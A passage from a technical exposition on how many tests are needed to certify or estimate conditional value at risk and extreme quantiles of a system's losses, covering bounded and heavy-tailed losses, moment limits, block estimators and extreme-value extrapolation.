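where kl is the divergence between two coins used in the two-point inequality. If t = 0 and no test produces a loss, the left side is −ln(1 − U), and U is the familiar zero-failure limit, 1 − δ^(1/n). If there are losses, only their total matters. One loss of 1 or ten losses of 0.1 both raise the number of tests needed in the example from 30 million to about 57 million.

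Sometimes a tester can measure each loss only approximately, by averaging repeated noisy trials under the same conditions. Fotias shows that the certificate is still valid then, because the noise can only raise the expected value of (L − t)+. But the repeated trials don't add to n, which counts independently drawn conditions.

### Estimating the CVaR

Estimating the CVaR to within ε is harder. Mansouri's proof compares two systems that lose B with probabilities α/2 and α/2 + c√(α/n), where c is a small constant, and otherwise lose nothing. Their CVaRs differ by cB/√(nα). When two failure rates are small and close together, the KL divergence between them is roughly the square of their difference divided by twice the rate. Here the divergence is about c²/n per sample, so the total over n samples is about c², regardless of n and α. Because c is small, no estimator can reliably distinguish the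 two systems. An error of order B/√(nα) is therefore unavoidable, and reducing it to ε takes on the order of B²/(αε²) samples.

If nα is about 1 or less, Mansouri instead compares systems with failure rates of α/2 and α, whose CVaRs are B/2 and B. At α = 10⁻⁶, the probability of seeing no failures in a million tests is 61% for the first system and 37% for the second, so it is hard to tell the two apart from the data.

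With α = 10⁻⁶, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, the number of samples needed is on the order of 100 million. The two-point inequality gives the constant factor. An estimator accurate to within 0.1 can distinguish two CVaRs that are slightly more than 0.2 apart. Distinguishing failure rates of 0.5α and 0.7α with a 5% chance of error either way takes at least 83 million samples. Rates of 0.8α and α are harder to distinguish and raise the minimum to 123 million. For systems that lose either B or nothing, the CVaR computed from the sample needs about 350 million samples to reach this accuracy, by a normal approximation.

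The table compares the two tasks for α = 10⁻⁶, B = 1 and δ = 0.05.

| ε | Certify CVaR ≤ ε from a clean record | Estimate CVaR to within ε (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15.0 million | 28.3 million |
| 0.1 | 30.0 million | 123 million |
| 0.05 | 59.9 million | 512 million |
| 0.01 | 300 million | 13.2 billion |

Halving ε doubles the first count and roughly quadruples the second. Cutting α in half doubles both.

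Certifying a system that sometimes fails falls between these two cases. Suppose the limit is 0.1, each test gives a loss of either 0 or 1, and the true CVaR is 0.05. By the two-point inequality, a rule that passes this system 90% of the time needs at least 155 million tests. If the true CVaR is 0.08, it needs at least 1.1 billion. The number of tests also depends on how the losses are distributed. The system described above whose worst outcomes all have a loss of 0.05 also has a CVaR of 0.05, but it needs only 57 million tests.

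The sample CVaR also tends to be too low, which is dangerous for a certificate because it understates the risk. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) proves that the average sample CVaR never exceeds the true CVaR and can fall below it by an amount of order B/√(nα). This happens because the CVaR formula takes a minimum over t, and the sample version uses the t that gives the lowest value on the observed data. For a system that loses B with probability exactly α = 10⁻⁶, the true CVaR is B, but the average sample CVaR is 0.63B after a million tests and 0.96B after a hundred million.

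Knowing the quantile in advance would not help, because the lower bounds come only from comparing systems that lose B with probability at most α, and these all have the same quantile, zero. Mansouri makes this point about private estimation, where the same kind of comparison shows that the difficulty lies in averaging the tail and would remain even if the threshold were known.

Mansouri mainly studies differential privacy, which requires that changing any one record alter the probability of any published result by at most a factor e^κ. A smaller κ gives stronger protection. One record can move the sample CVaR by B/(nα), so a standard method adds random noise with an average size of B/(κnα). Mansouri proves that, for κ up to 1, every private method has an error of at least this order in the worst case. The total error is then of order B/√(nα) + B/(κnα), capped at B. For a target accuracy of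 ε, the second term is larger only if κ is below about ε/B. With κ = 0.1 and a hundred million records at α = 10⁻⁶, the average size of the noise is a tenth of B.

### Why the count grows as 1/α and not 1/α²

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, gives a far larger count because it depends only on the range of the quantity being averaged. For a fixed t, the CVaR formula averages t + (L − t)+/α, which can vary over a range as wide as B/α. The resulting count is (B/α)² ln(1/δ)/(2ε²) samples, or 150 trillion in the one-in-a-million example.

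This greatly overstates the requirement. The averaged quantity can be as large as a million, but when t is at the quantile it is large only about once in a million tests. Its variance is at most

E[((L − t)+)²]/α² ≤ B × E[(L − t)+]/α² ≤ B × CVaR/α.

The first inequality holds because the excess (L − t)+ never exceeds B. The second holds because E[(L − t)+] equals α(CVaR − t) when t is the quantile. Since CVaR is at most B, the variance is at most B²/α, whereas the squared range is B²/α².

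Bernstein's inequality uses both the variance and the range. With probability at least 1 − δ, it limits the error in one direction to

B√(2 ln(1/δ)/(nα)) + B ln(1/δ)/(3nα).

The tail level α now appears only in the product nα, the expected tail count. For ε = 0.1, the expression gives a required count of about 619, or about 619 million tests at α = 10⁻⁶. Hoeffding's inequality requires 240,000 times as many.

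This calculation assumes that t is known. When t must be estimated from the same data, Mansouri uses a version of Bernstein's inequality that holds for all thresholds at once. For any u ≥ 1, the sample CVaR is then within a constant times B√(u/(nα)) of the true value, except with probability at most 4e^(−u). This matches the lower bound in n, α and B, so for bounded losses the number of samples needed grows as 1/α when B, the accuracy and the confidence level are fixed.

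### From Brown to a bound that adapts to the risk

Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson (2020), in *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk*, trace inequalities of this kind to Brown (2007), whose results covered bounded, continuous losses. Those results had the right dependence on α when the sample CVaR is too low, the error that matters for a certificate, but not when it is too high. Wang and Gao (2010) corrected the dependence for the case where it is too high, also assuming known upper and lower limits on the loss.

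Thomas and Learned-Miller removed the continuity assumption in 2019 and needed only an upper limit on the loss. Their bound did very well in experiments at moderate tail levels, but those results are a poor guide to very small ones, because its width grows as 1/α, while Brown's grows as 1/√α. The bound allows for an error of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) at every point of the distribution function, which is very large compared with a tail of one in a million. With a clean record, certifying ε = 0.1 at this tail level takes 150 trillion tests, the same number as with Hoeffding's inequality.

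The paper also stated that the upper bound did not depend on the largest possible loss, B. Thomas (2020) corrected this in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*, explaining that the bound is instead independent of the smallest possible loss. The original statement could not have been right. If B grows while p and n stay fixed, a system that loses B with probability p produces a clean record just as often, but its CVaR of pB/α grows without limit. An upper bound that did not depend on B would therefore fail for a large enough B.

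Mhammedi and colleagues use another description of CVaR, as the largest average loss obtainable by reweighting the outcomes with weights that average one and never exceed 1/α. The worst reweighting puts as much weight as it can on the largest losses. Multiplying each loss by its weight gives a new variable whose mean is the CVaR, so inequalities for ordinary means apply to it. This variable can be as large as B/α, but its mean square is at most B × CVaR/α, by the same reasoning as the variance calculation above. They need a further step because the weights in a finite sample don't average exactly one.

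Up to constant factors, the resulting inequality says that the true CVaR exceeds the sample CVaR by at most

√(B × CVaR × ln(1/δ)/(nα)) + B ln(1/δ)/(nα).

Earlier bounds had B² under the root, and replacing one factor of B with the CVaR connects the two lower bounds. When the CVaR is close to B, reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of B²/(αε²) samples, as in Mansouri's comparison. When the CVaR is no larger than ε, this falls to the order of B/(αε), as for Fotias's clean record. The tester doesn't know the true CVaR, but a short algebraic lemma in the same paper allows the sample CVaR to be used instead, with slightly larger constants.

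The constants still matter. On a clean record, the inequality certifies ε = 0.1 at α = 10⁻⁶ and δ = 0.05 after roughly 150 million tests, about five times the minimum. This figure doubles one term in the published theorem, because the proof relies on Bennett's inequality, which gives a term twice as large. The zero-failure test is the better choice for a tester who expects a clean record, while the general inequality is more useful when some losses are likely.

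The factor B × CVaR can also be too conservative, because it reflects the variance of systems whose losses are either 0 or B. Systems with many moderate tail losses have lower variance, and a well-chosen threshold can take advantage of this, as it did for robot Y.

### Choosing among several systems

The same limits apply to a developer who only wants to find the system with the lowest CVaR. Mansouri shows this by converting a problem about means into one about CVaR. For any loss A between 0 and B, the proof defines a new loss L that equals a fresh draw of A with probability α and zero otherwise. The CVaR of L at level α is then exactly the mean of A.

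To see why, take t ≥ 0. The CVaR formula contains E[(L − t)+]/α, and since L is a draw of A only with probability α, this equals E[(A − t)+]. The whole expression is therefore

t + E[(A − t)+] = E[max(A, t)],

which is at least E[A] and equals it at t = 0. Negative values of t only make the expression larger.

The construction turns any method for estimating CVaR into a method for estimating ordinary means. It builds a CVaR data set of n records, each of which is the next draw of A with probability α and zero otherwise. This uses about nα draws, and 4nα are enough except with a probability that falls exponentially in nα. A method that did well on n CVaR samples would then estimate the mean of A equally well from at most 4nα ordinary observations. Known lower bounds for means rule this out when nα is too small. At a tail level of one in a million, a hundred million samples contain about as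 much information as a hundred ordinary observations.

The known lower bound for means implies that choosing among M candidate systems carries an unavoidable error of order B√(ln M/(nα)) in the CVaR of the chosen system, compared with the best one. Picking the system with the lowest sample CVaR achieves an error of this order, since Mansouri's concentration bound can cover all M candidates at once. An error of ε therefore requires n of order B² ln M/(αε²), so the number of candidates matters much less than the tail level. Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 multiplies the sample size by about 2.5 (using ln 2M, as Mansouri does), while reducing α tenfold multiplies it by 10.

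In this result n counts test cases, and the developer runs each case on all M systems, for a total of Mn runs. An engineer who tries a hundred control programs and wants to certify the best can divide δ = 0.05 equally among them, which makes a clean-record certificate valid for whichever program the engineer picks. At α = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.1, this raises the number of test cases from 30 million to 76 million, and running them on every program takes 7.6 billion runs. Testing only the chosen program on a fresh sample takes 30 million runs, plus those used to select it.

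A bound with ln M can't be used when there are infinitely many candidates. The main theorem of Mhammedi and colleagues covers learners that output a probability distribution over systems. It replaces ln M with the KL divergence between this distribution and one fixed before the learner sees the data, so the bound depends on how much the data changed the learner's distribution.

Levy and colleagues prove a lower bound on the samples needed to choose continuous parameters, such as those of a model. The parameters lie in a ball of radius R, and the loss is convex and changes by at most G per unit of distance. Any algorithm that uses fewer than about (GR)²/(αε²) samples will, for some distribution, choose parameters whose CVaR is more than ε above the lowest achievable. Here GR replaces B because it is the largest possible loss in the construction.

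The proof again uses two distributions that are hard to tell apart, both close to a coin that lands heads with probability α. The bound holds even for a model with one parameter, and even if each sample reveals the loss for every possible value of that parameter. The limit therefore comes from the amount of data, and a better search method or a simpler model would not remove it.

Levy and colleagues also give an algorithm that comes within logarithmic factors of this bound. An older approach applies ordinary gradient descent to the CVaR formula, adjusting t along with the parameters, and its guarantee requires on the order of 1/(α²ε²) samples. As with Hoeffding's inequality, the problem is that while t is well below the quantile, far more than a fraction α of outcomes exceed it, and each contributes a gradient magnified by 1/α. Levy and colleagues' algorithm computes the CVaR within small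 random batches, which sets t automatically. In image classification experiments, the errors from using batches became negligible with as few as 10 examples per batch, far fewer than the worst-case theory suggests. Mansouri's guarantee for private convex learning, published six years later, still has an error term of order 1/(α√n), which corresponds to a sample count growing as 1/α².

The dependence on α can compound when a system makes a sequence of decisions. In *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Wang and Huang (2022) study a criterion that takes the worst fraction α of outcomes at each of H steps. Their upper bound on the cumulative shortfall from the best policy includes a factor that can reach 1/√(α^(H−1)), though it is smaller if the rarest reachable state is common enough.

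## How many samples CVaR needs when the largest loss is unknown

The sample counts for CVaR in the previous section all grow with B, the largest possible loss. For many systems, nobody can name B with confidence. Without some limit on the losses, no finite number of tests can certify a CVaR.

### Why no number of tests is enough

Replacing a small fraction η < α of any safe system P0's outcomes with a huge loss H that P0 never produces gives a new system P1. The KL divergence KL(P0, P1) is −ln(1 − η), which goes to zero with η. The CVaR of P1 is at least ηH/α, because the worst fraction α of its outcomes includes all the replaced ones. Any H above αε/η therefore makes P1 unsafe, however small η is.

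As with failure probabilities, a valid rule that certifies P0 with probability 1 − γ must keep (1 − γ)(1 − η)^n, the chance that P1 passes without producing a huge loss, at or below δ. The adversary can make η arbitrarily small and raise H to compensate, so 1 − γ can be no larger than δ. At δ = 0.05, a valid rule passes a harmless system at most 5% of the time, which is no better than ignoring the data and certifying 5% of systems at random.

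Robot Y's CVaR at α = 0.05 is 10, and the limit is 20. If one shift in a million instead costs slightly more than $500 million, the CVaR rises above 20, and a test of a thousand shifts misses this 99.9% of the time. If the tester runs ten million shifts, the adversary can switch to a loss of just over $5 trillion in one shift in ten billion, which the longer test also misses 99.9% of the time. It is reasonable to believe that a warehouse robot can't do $5 trillion of damage, but that is a claim about B that comes from knowledge of warehouses, not from the test record.

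*The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* (Bahadur and Savage, 1956) proved the corresponding result for the ordinary mean. *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (Chen, 2023) treats the one-sided case needed here, an upper confidence bound on the mean of a non-negative quantity, and covers procedures that use randomness or whose sample size depends on the data seen so far. The same difficulty applies to CVaR, because Mansouri's conversion of means into CVaRs would turn a working CVaR certificate into one for means.

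Assuming that the variance is finite does not help, because P1 has a finite variance whenever P0 does. The tester needs an actual number.

The same problem arises when choosing between systems. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* shows that, if the loss distributions are unrestricted, any rule with a guaranteed error probability needs an infinite number of samples on average to find the system with the lowest CVaR. Its results for quantiles require no restriction on the distributions. If a safe system exceeds the limit with probability p, the nearest system that violates the quantile limit is at a divergence of kl(p, α), which doesn't depend on the size of the losses. Replacing a fraction η of outcomes raises the exceedance probability by at most η, whatever H is. So 2,995,731 clean tests still certify a one-in-a-million quantile at δ = 0.05 for a system with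 no known ceiling on its losses, but they give no upper bound on its CVaR.

### Limiting a moment instead of the loss

The usual substitute for B is a bound on a moment, E[L^(1+λ)] ≤ M, for some λ > 0. With λ = 1, this bounds the mean square of the loss, and so its variance. A smaller λ allows heavier tails, including some with infinite variance. Losses can still be any size, but large ones must be rare. A loss t with probability p contributes p × t^(1+λ) to the moment, so t can be at most (M/p)^(1/(1+λ)).

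Consider a system that causes this largest permitted loss with probability p ≤ α and otherwise does no damage. Its CVaR is

pt/α = M^(1/(1+λ)) × p^(λ/(1+λ)) / α.

This equals the tolerance ε when

p = (αε)^((1+λ)/λ) / M^(1/λ).

The clean-record argument then applies with this p as the failure probability to be ruled out. For a rule that always passes some harmless system,

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (−ln(1 − p)) ≈ M^(1/λ) ln(1/δ) / (αε)^((1+λ)/λ).

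The zero-failure test is valid at exactly this count, for the same reason as with bounded losses. Hölder's inequality now bounds E[L] by M^(1/(1+λ)) × P(L > 0)^(λ/(1+λ)), so if CVaR exceeds ε, P(L > 0) must exceed p.

With λ = 1, the count is M ln(1/δ)/(αε)², so it grows as 1/α². With λ = 1/2, it grows as 1/α³. As λ increases, the exponent of 1/α falls towards 1, and if M = B^(1+λ), the count approaches the one for bounded losses, B ln(1/δ)/(αε).

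At small tail levels, knowing a bound on the largest loss greatly reduces the number of tests needed. For α = 10⁻⁶, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a tester needs 30 million clean tests if they know that no loss exceeds 1, but 300 trillion if they know only that the mean square of the loss is at most 1. In the second case, the tests must also rule out a loss of ten million that occurs once in 100 trillion uses.

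At ordinary tail levels, the number of extra samples needed when the largest loss is unknown is more manageable. If small losses are common, the tester can again count only losses above a threshold t as failures, with ε − t in place of ε. Suppose a tester of robot Y has no upper bound on the damage but knows that the mean squared damage is at most 208, the value for robot X. With t = 10, the test is valid with 2,491 shifts, compared with 538 when the tester knows that B is 100.

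### Where the moment limit comes from

M cannot be determined from the data. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* points out that two distributions can be almost indistinguishable in KL divergence and still have moments that are arbitrarily far apart. The adversary's construction with η and H changes the moment just as it changes the CVaR. The paper suggests estimating the moment from data and multiplying it by a large factor, but notes that justifying this requires further assumptions that are equally hard to verify.

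Sometimes there is a better basis for choosing M. In a simulation the input distributions are known, and mathematical arguments can sometimes bound the moments of the output. In finance, long experience gives a rough idea of which moments exist. The same paper cites research that puts the highest finite moment of stock returns between the second and the fifth, and that of daily exchange rates between the first and the second. Such estimates help in choosing λ, but choosing M is still a matter of judgement.

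### Estimating and choosing under a moment limit

Estimating CVaR is no easier than certifying it. A system that causes the largest permitted loss with probability 1/n shows no loss in n tests about 37% of the time, and its CVaR is M^(1/(1+λ)) / (α n^(λ/(1+λ))). After such a clean record, any estimate is wrong by at least half of this value, either for that system or for a harmless one. Reducing the error to ε therefore takes n of order M^(1/λ)/(αε)^((1+λ)/λ), the same order as certification from a clean record. For bounded losses, estimation takes about B/ε times as many samples as certification. With λ at most 1, that gap disappears, because ruling out the rare large loss already takes about as many samples as estimation.

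Mulumudi and colleagues prove this rate for the problem of choosing among N candidate systems. In their construction a rare event occurs with total probability p, of order ln N/n, and takes one of several forms. Each candidate suffers the largest permitted loss on half of the forms. Under each of N possible distributions, one candidate happens to avoid the half that is slightly more common. The data don't reveal which distribution is the true one, so any method picks a worse candidate at least a constant fraction of the time. The expected excess in CVaR is at least a constant times

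(M^(1/(1+λ)) / α) × (ln N / n)^(λ/(1+λ)).

The calculations of the loss gap and the KL divergence are correct, but one step needs fixing. The proof labels the candidates with binary codewords of length log₂ N and requires every two codewords to differ in at least a quarter of their places. Only about N codewords of that length exist, so N of them cannot all be that far apart when N is large. Longer codewords fix the problem, and the result still holds because the length cancels out of both calculations.

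The theorem also requires n to be at least a constant times ln N/α. This keeps p below α/2, where the CVaR is simply the mean loss divided by α. The condition might look like a gap in the bound for small samples, but the situation there is worse. With fewer tests than this, the adversary can set p = α/2, and the unavoidable error is then a fixed fraction of

C = (M/α)^(1/(1+λ)),

which is the largest CVaR that the moment limit permits. Until n reaches the order of 1/α, additional tests don't improve the worst case at all.

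Changing a single observation can also reverse a choice based on the sample CVaR. Mulumudi and colleagues construct pairs of systems in which one has a strictly lower CVaR, yet such a reversal has probability at least of order n^(−λ)/(ln n)². This bound falls slowly as n grows, roughly as 1/√n when λ = 1/2.

### Whether the count grows as 1/α or 1/α²

For bounded losses the count grows as 1/α, and for a finite mean square it grows as 1/α². Most of the discrepancy comes from what stays fixed as α shrinks. In terms of C, the number of clean tests needed is approximately

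n ≈ (ln(1/δ)/α) × (C/ε)^((1+λ)/λ).

If the tolerance is a fixed fraction of C, the number of samples needed grows as 1/α for every λ. The table uses α = 10⁻⁶, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05.

| Assumption | Growth with M fixed | Tests if M = 1 | Tests if C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses at most 1 | 1/α | 30 million | 30 million |
| λ = 3 | 1/α^(4/3) | 6.5 billion | 65 million |
| λ = 1 | 1/α² | 300 trillion | 300 million |
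| λ = 1/2 | 1/α³ | 3.0 × 10²¹ | 3.0 billion |
| λ = 1/4 | 1/α⁵ | 3.0 × 10³⁵ | 300 billion |

With M = 1 and λ = 1, the worst millionth of outcomes can have an average loss of up to 1,000, so a tolerance of 0.1 is extremely precise. In the last column M is 10⁻⁶, so the average of L^(1+λ) over the worst millionth is at most 1. With λ = 1 and M = αB², the estimation bound becomes B²/(αε²), the same as Mansouri's for bounded losses.

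The third column applies when the tester has a moment limit based on everyday losses, which stays the same as α shrinks. To use the fourth, the tester must know how severe the rare accidents themselves can be. That is a stronger claim, and everyday experience with the system is poor evidence for it. Even then, the heavier tails raise the number of tests from 30 million for bounded losses to 3 billion at λ = 1/2.

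### Errors that are too low and errors that are too high

The counts above come from clean records. When some tests produce losses, the effect of heavy tails depends on the direction of the error.

A sample average of non-negative losses seldom falls far below the true mean, because that would require many observations to be low together. For λ = 1 and a threshold t ≥ 0 fixed in advance, the inequality e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 for x ≥ 0 leads to the upper bound

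U = t + (average of (L − t)+)/α + √(2M ln(1/δ)/n)/α,

which is valid for every distribution that meets the moment limit. With t = 0 and a clean record, it certifies ε after twice the minimum number of tests. So a certificate can have a logarithmic dependence on δ even when the tail is heavy, without any special estimator.

*Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* gives a bound that remains valid when the tester watches the results and stops at any time. The bound is the largest CVaR among distributions that meet the moment limit and lie within a divergence of about (ln(1/δ) + 3 ln n)/n from the observed data. On a clean record, the ln(1/δ) term in the minimum count becomes ln(1/δ) + 3 ln n. This raises the 300 trillion tests in the example about 38-fold.

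Overestimates are far more common, because a single observation can cause one. Bartl and Eckstein (2026) study them in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of the Expected Shortfall Risk* for Pareto losses, which insurers often use as a model. Above some minimum x0, a Pareto loss exceeds t with probability (x0/t)^a, and the tail is heavier when a is smaller. The sample CVaR is the sum of the largest nα losses divided by nα, so one loss of size nαs raises it to at least s. The chance that at least one of n losses is this large is roughly n(x0/(nαs))^a, which falls only as 1/n^(a−1). With a = 2.2, doubling n cuts this chance by a factor of 2.3. For light tails, the chance of such an error falls exponentially in n.

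An overestimate can keep a safe system from being certified, though it doesn't make a certificate false. It also matters to anyone who needs the CVaR itself, for example to decide how much capital to set aside. Let σ/√n be the standard deviation of the sample CVaR in large samples. Bartl and Eckstein show that, for some distribution, the sample CVaR misses the true value by at least sσ with probability at least 1/(16ns²). In the worst case, the number of samples needed to keep this probability below δ therefore grows as 1/δ. Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 takes 100 times as many samples, compared with about 2.5 times as many if the number grew as ln(1/δ).

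This contradicts a theorem of Mulumudi and colleagues, in which overestimates by the plain sample CVaR also depend logarithmically on δ. Their calculation produces a power of 1/δ, and the logarithm appears only in the last step, where they cite known results. Bartl and Eckstein's Pareto example rules out this logarithmic dependence. The lower bound for choosing doesn't depend on the theorem.

With estimators that limit the influence of extreme observations, the number of samples needed can grow logarithmically in 1/δ. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019) proves an upper bound on the failure probability that corresponds to a sample count of order ln(1/δ)/(αε)^((1+λ)/λ), with the same exponent as the lower bound. However, the constant in this upper bound depends on the unknown distribution, so a tester cannot use it to calculate how many tests to run. *Learning with CVaR-based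 feedback under potentially heavy tails* notes this dependence in this line of work.

### An estimator built from blocks

Bartl and Eckstein's estimator divides the data into blocks, computes the sample CVaR of each, and takes two central percentiles of these block values (the 50th and 60th in their experiments). If the sample CVaR of the whole data set lies between the two percentiles, the estimator returns it. Otherwise, it returns the nearer percentile. One very large loss can distort the whole-sample CVaR and the value of one block, but it hardly moves the central percentiles.

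They compared the block estimator with the sample CVaR on Pareto losses with a = 2.2, at α = 0.1. Each of a million simulated data sets had 3,250 losses, split into 13 blocks of 250. The true CVaR was about 5.2. In 13,637 data sets, the sample CVaR was off by more than 1. The block estimator was off by that much in 1,568. The largest sample CVaR was 98.98, which a single loss of around 30,000 would explain, and the largest block estimate was 7.83.

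The choice of percentiles matters for safety because most block values fall below the true CVaR and a few fall far above it, so their median tends to be too low. Extending the range to the 60th percentile offsets this. For light-tailed losses, such as normal ones, the sample CVaR was very good, and the block estimator almost matched it.

The error bound for the block estimator has a second term, which depends on how steep the quantile function is. Let D be the maximum rate at which the quantile changes with the tail level between α/2 and 2α. The error is at most sσ + 10Ds², except with probability e^(−ns²/700). When s is of order 1/√n, the second term is of order D/n.

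The same D/n term affects the sample CVaR. The fraction of the sample above the true quantile typically differs from α by about √(α/n), and losses across that difference can be up to D√(α/n) away from the quantile. Multiplying these two amounts and dividing by α gives D/n. In Bartl and Eckstein's example, all of the worst outcomes have the same loss, and the losses just below them are smaller. If the sample contains too few of the worst outcomes, smaller losses make up the rest of its worst α fraction, and the sample CVaR is too low.

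The D/n term is minor for smooth tails. For exponential losses with mean 1, D is 1/α for the quantile at α itself and σ is about √(2/α), so D/n drops below σ/√n once n exceeds 1/(2α), which is 500,000 at a tail level of one in a million. Where the quantile jumps, D is infinite and the guarantee does not apply.

### The tail samples are still necessary

The block estimator improves the dependence on δ, but it still needs many losses from the tail. The simulated data sets contained about 325 tail losses each. A Pareto tail has the same shape at every level, so the same relative accuracy at a tail level of one in a million would take about 325 million tests.

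The proven guarantee needs many more samples. It requires s to be below √α/6 and n to be at least 140/s², so n must exceed 5,040/α. For a failure probability of 0.05, the requirement rises to about 75,500/α, or about 75.5 billion tests when α is one in a million. Bartl and Eckstein believe that the constants can be improved considerably, but their lower bound for arbitrary estimators shows that the factor 1/α is unavoidable.

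That bound compares two systems that rarely fail. One loses b with probability α/4, and the other loses 1.41b with probability α/8. They have the same σ, but their CVaRs are 0.25b and 0.18b. With fewer than about 4 ln(1/δ)/α tests, each system has a probability above δ of showing no losses. An estimator returns the same estimate for both systems when it sees no losses, so it is too far from the true CVaR of at least one of them. At δ = 0.05 and a tail level of one in a million, any estimator needs about 12 million tests to distinguish 0.25b from 0.18b reliably.

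Financial firms often have far less data than this. Bartl and Eckstein give the example of α = 0.01 with 250 observations, which puts two or three losses in the tail. They conclude that purely nonparametric estimators must fail in such cases and suggest combining the blocks with a parametric model of the tail.

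## Whether assumptions about the tail can replace samples

A common objection to minimax bounds is that they depend on the worst distribution in the class, which may be so contrived that nobody expects to encounter it. The loss distributions of real systems often have tails that decay smoothly.

For a certificate, though, a single unsafe alternative that the tester cannot exclude is enough for the bound to apply. The earlier proofs construct one by replacing slightly more than a fraction α of a safe system's outcomes with severe losses. This alternative is realistic, since it describes any program with a serious bug in a rarely used branch. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) cites a database of problem reports for large IBM systems. In each of nine products, about a third of the faults were so rare that each would cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years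 of running.

Two kinds of assumption might exclude such an alternative. Extreme-value theory assumes that the far tail continues the shape of the nearer tail, and a Bayesian prior gives rare faults a low probability before testing starts. (The moment limits of the previous section restrict how large rare losses can be, but the tests must still show how often they occur.)

### Extrapolating from common losses to rare ones

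The generalised Pareto model describes how far losses go beyond a high threshold u. Among losses above u, the probability that the excess is larger than x is

P(L − u > x) = (1 + ξx/w)^(−1/ξ),

where w is a scale and ξ is the tail index. If ξ is positive, the tail falls as a power of the loss. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes the exponential e^(−x/w), and if ξ is negative the losses have a maximum. As u rises, the excesses of most standard distributions approach this form. Deuber, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation and Inference of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions*, list the normal, Student-t and beta distributions among those that meet the necessary condition.

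For heavy tails, where ξ is positive, the condition is called regular variation. It says that far enough out, multiplying a threshold by c multiplies the exceedance probability by about c^(−1/ξ). Writing q(α) for the quantile at level α, this gives a formula that carries an estimate from a common level α₀ to a rarer level α:

q(α) ≈ q(α₀) × (α₀/α)^ξ.

The Hill estimator, the usual way to estimate ξ, divides each of the k largest losses by the (k+1)th largest and averages the logarithms of these ratios.

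If the model is exactly right, far fewer samples are needed. Suppose that P(L > x) = x^(−3) for every x above 1, so that ξ is 1/3, and that the tester knows the losses follow a power law but doesn't know its exponent. Estimating the one-in-a-million quantile to within 10%, with 95% probability, then takes about 9,000 samples, and estimating the one-in-a-billion quantile takes about 20,000. The number grows as the square of ln(1/α) instead of as 1/α, because every loss gives information about ξ, not just the extreme ones. Deuber and colleagues simulated samples of 1,000 losses from a distribution with a tail index of 1/3. Ordinary sample quantiles were badly biased at levels where nα was below 1, but extrapolating from the worst 10% of losses gave nearly unbiased estimates.

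Real losses follow a power law only in the tail, if at all, so the tester can use only the largest ones. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) calls the number of these losses, k, the effective sample size and notes that it is much smaller than the total number of samples, n. Suppose a tester has 100,000 samples and 100 of them exceed a loss of 10, so the quantile at 10⁻³ is about 10. Suppose also that the Hill estimate of the tail index ξ from those 100 losses is 1/3. Its standard deviation is about ξ/√k, so any index between 0.27 and 0.40 is plausible. If the tail is a power law, going from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ multiplies the quantile by 1,000^ξ, and the CVaR at level α is the quantile q(α) divided by 1 − ξ.

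| Tail index ξ | Multiplier 1,000^ξ | Quantile at 10⁻⁶ | CVaR at 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 6.5 | 65 | 88 |
| 0.33 | 10 | 100 | 150 |
| 0.40 | 15.8 | 158 | 264 |

If the limit on the quantile is 120, the system passes at the lower index and fails at the higher one. The error in the logarithm of the quantile is the error in ξ multiplied by ln(α₀/α), which is 6.9 here. *The coupling method in extreme value theory* (2019) shows more generally that the extrapolated quantile converges to the true one only if ln(nα)/√k goes to zero, so α cannot shrink arbitrarily fast. Still, a tester with a limit of 200 could accept the upper value of 158, having used a thirtieth of the samples that a bound without assumptions needs.

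### How closely the tail must follow a power law

The tester in this example would need roughly the 5,600 largest losses to narrow the answer to within 10%. The power law would then have to hold from the worst 5.6% of outcomes to the worst millionth. Using more losses reduces the random error but adds bias, because less extreme losses follow the power law less closely.

A second-order condition limits the bias. Carpentier and Kim (2013), in *Adaptive confidence intervals for the tail coefficient*, assume that for some constants C, D and β,

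|P(L > x) − Cx^(−1/ξ)| ≤ D x^(−(1+β)/ξ).

The tail settles into its power law sooner when β is larger. The smallest worst-case error any method can achieve in estimating ξ is of order n^(−β/(2β+1)). For very large β this is close to 1/√n, so halving the error takes about four times as many samples. It takes eight times as many at β = 1 and 64 times as many at β = 1/4.

The tester seldom knows β, but this adds little error when estimating ξ. *Adaptive and minimax optimal estimation of the tail coefficient* (2013) gives a method that increases the error by a factor of only (ln ln n)^(β/(2β+1)) and proves that no method can avoid this increase. With a million samples and β = 1, the factor is about 1.4.

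A certificate needs a valid interval for ξ, which is harder to get. Carpentier and Kim prove that no interval can be valid for every tail in their class and also be as narrow as the true β would allow. Such an interval exists only if the class excludes tails that are very close to a better-behaved group but don't belong to it. The tester cannot tell from the sample whether the true tail is one of those, so the tester has to assume it isn't.

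Lederer, Sabourin and Taheri (2025), in *Adaptive tail index estimation*, do not assume a second-order condition. They split the error of the Hill estimate into a random part, which they can calculate, and a bias, which they leave unspecified. With k = 100 and δ = 0.05, their formula limits the random part to 34% of ξ, compared with 20% in the normal approximation used above. Their rule for choosing k does nearly as well as an ideal choice, but the guarantee depends on how large that ideal k is. They conjecture that no universal method can determine its size without further assumptions.

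Another test case is a tail that follows one power law up to a cut-off and a different one beyond it. This tail satisfies even a strong second-order condition, because it is an exact power law beyond the cut-off, yet the Hill estimate does poorly when the cut-off is unknown. If the cut-off lies beyond the largest observed loss, no choice of k can reveal it.

### A failure mode that the sample misses

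If the safe system has the power-law losses P(L > x) = x^(−3) from before, its one-in-a-million quantile is 100 and its CVaR at that level is 150. Adding a separate fault that causes a loss of 1,000 in one use in a million raises both to about 1,000.

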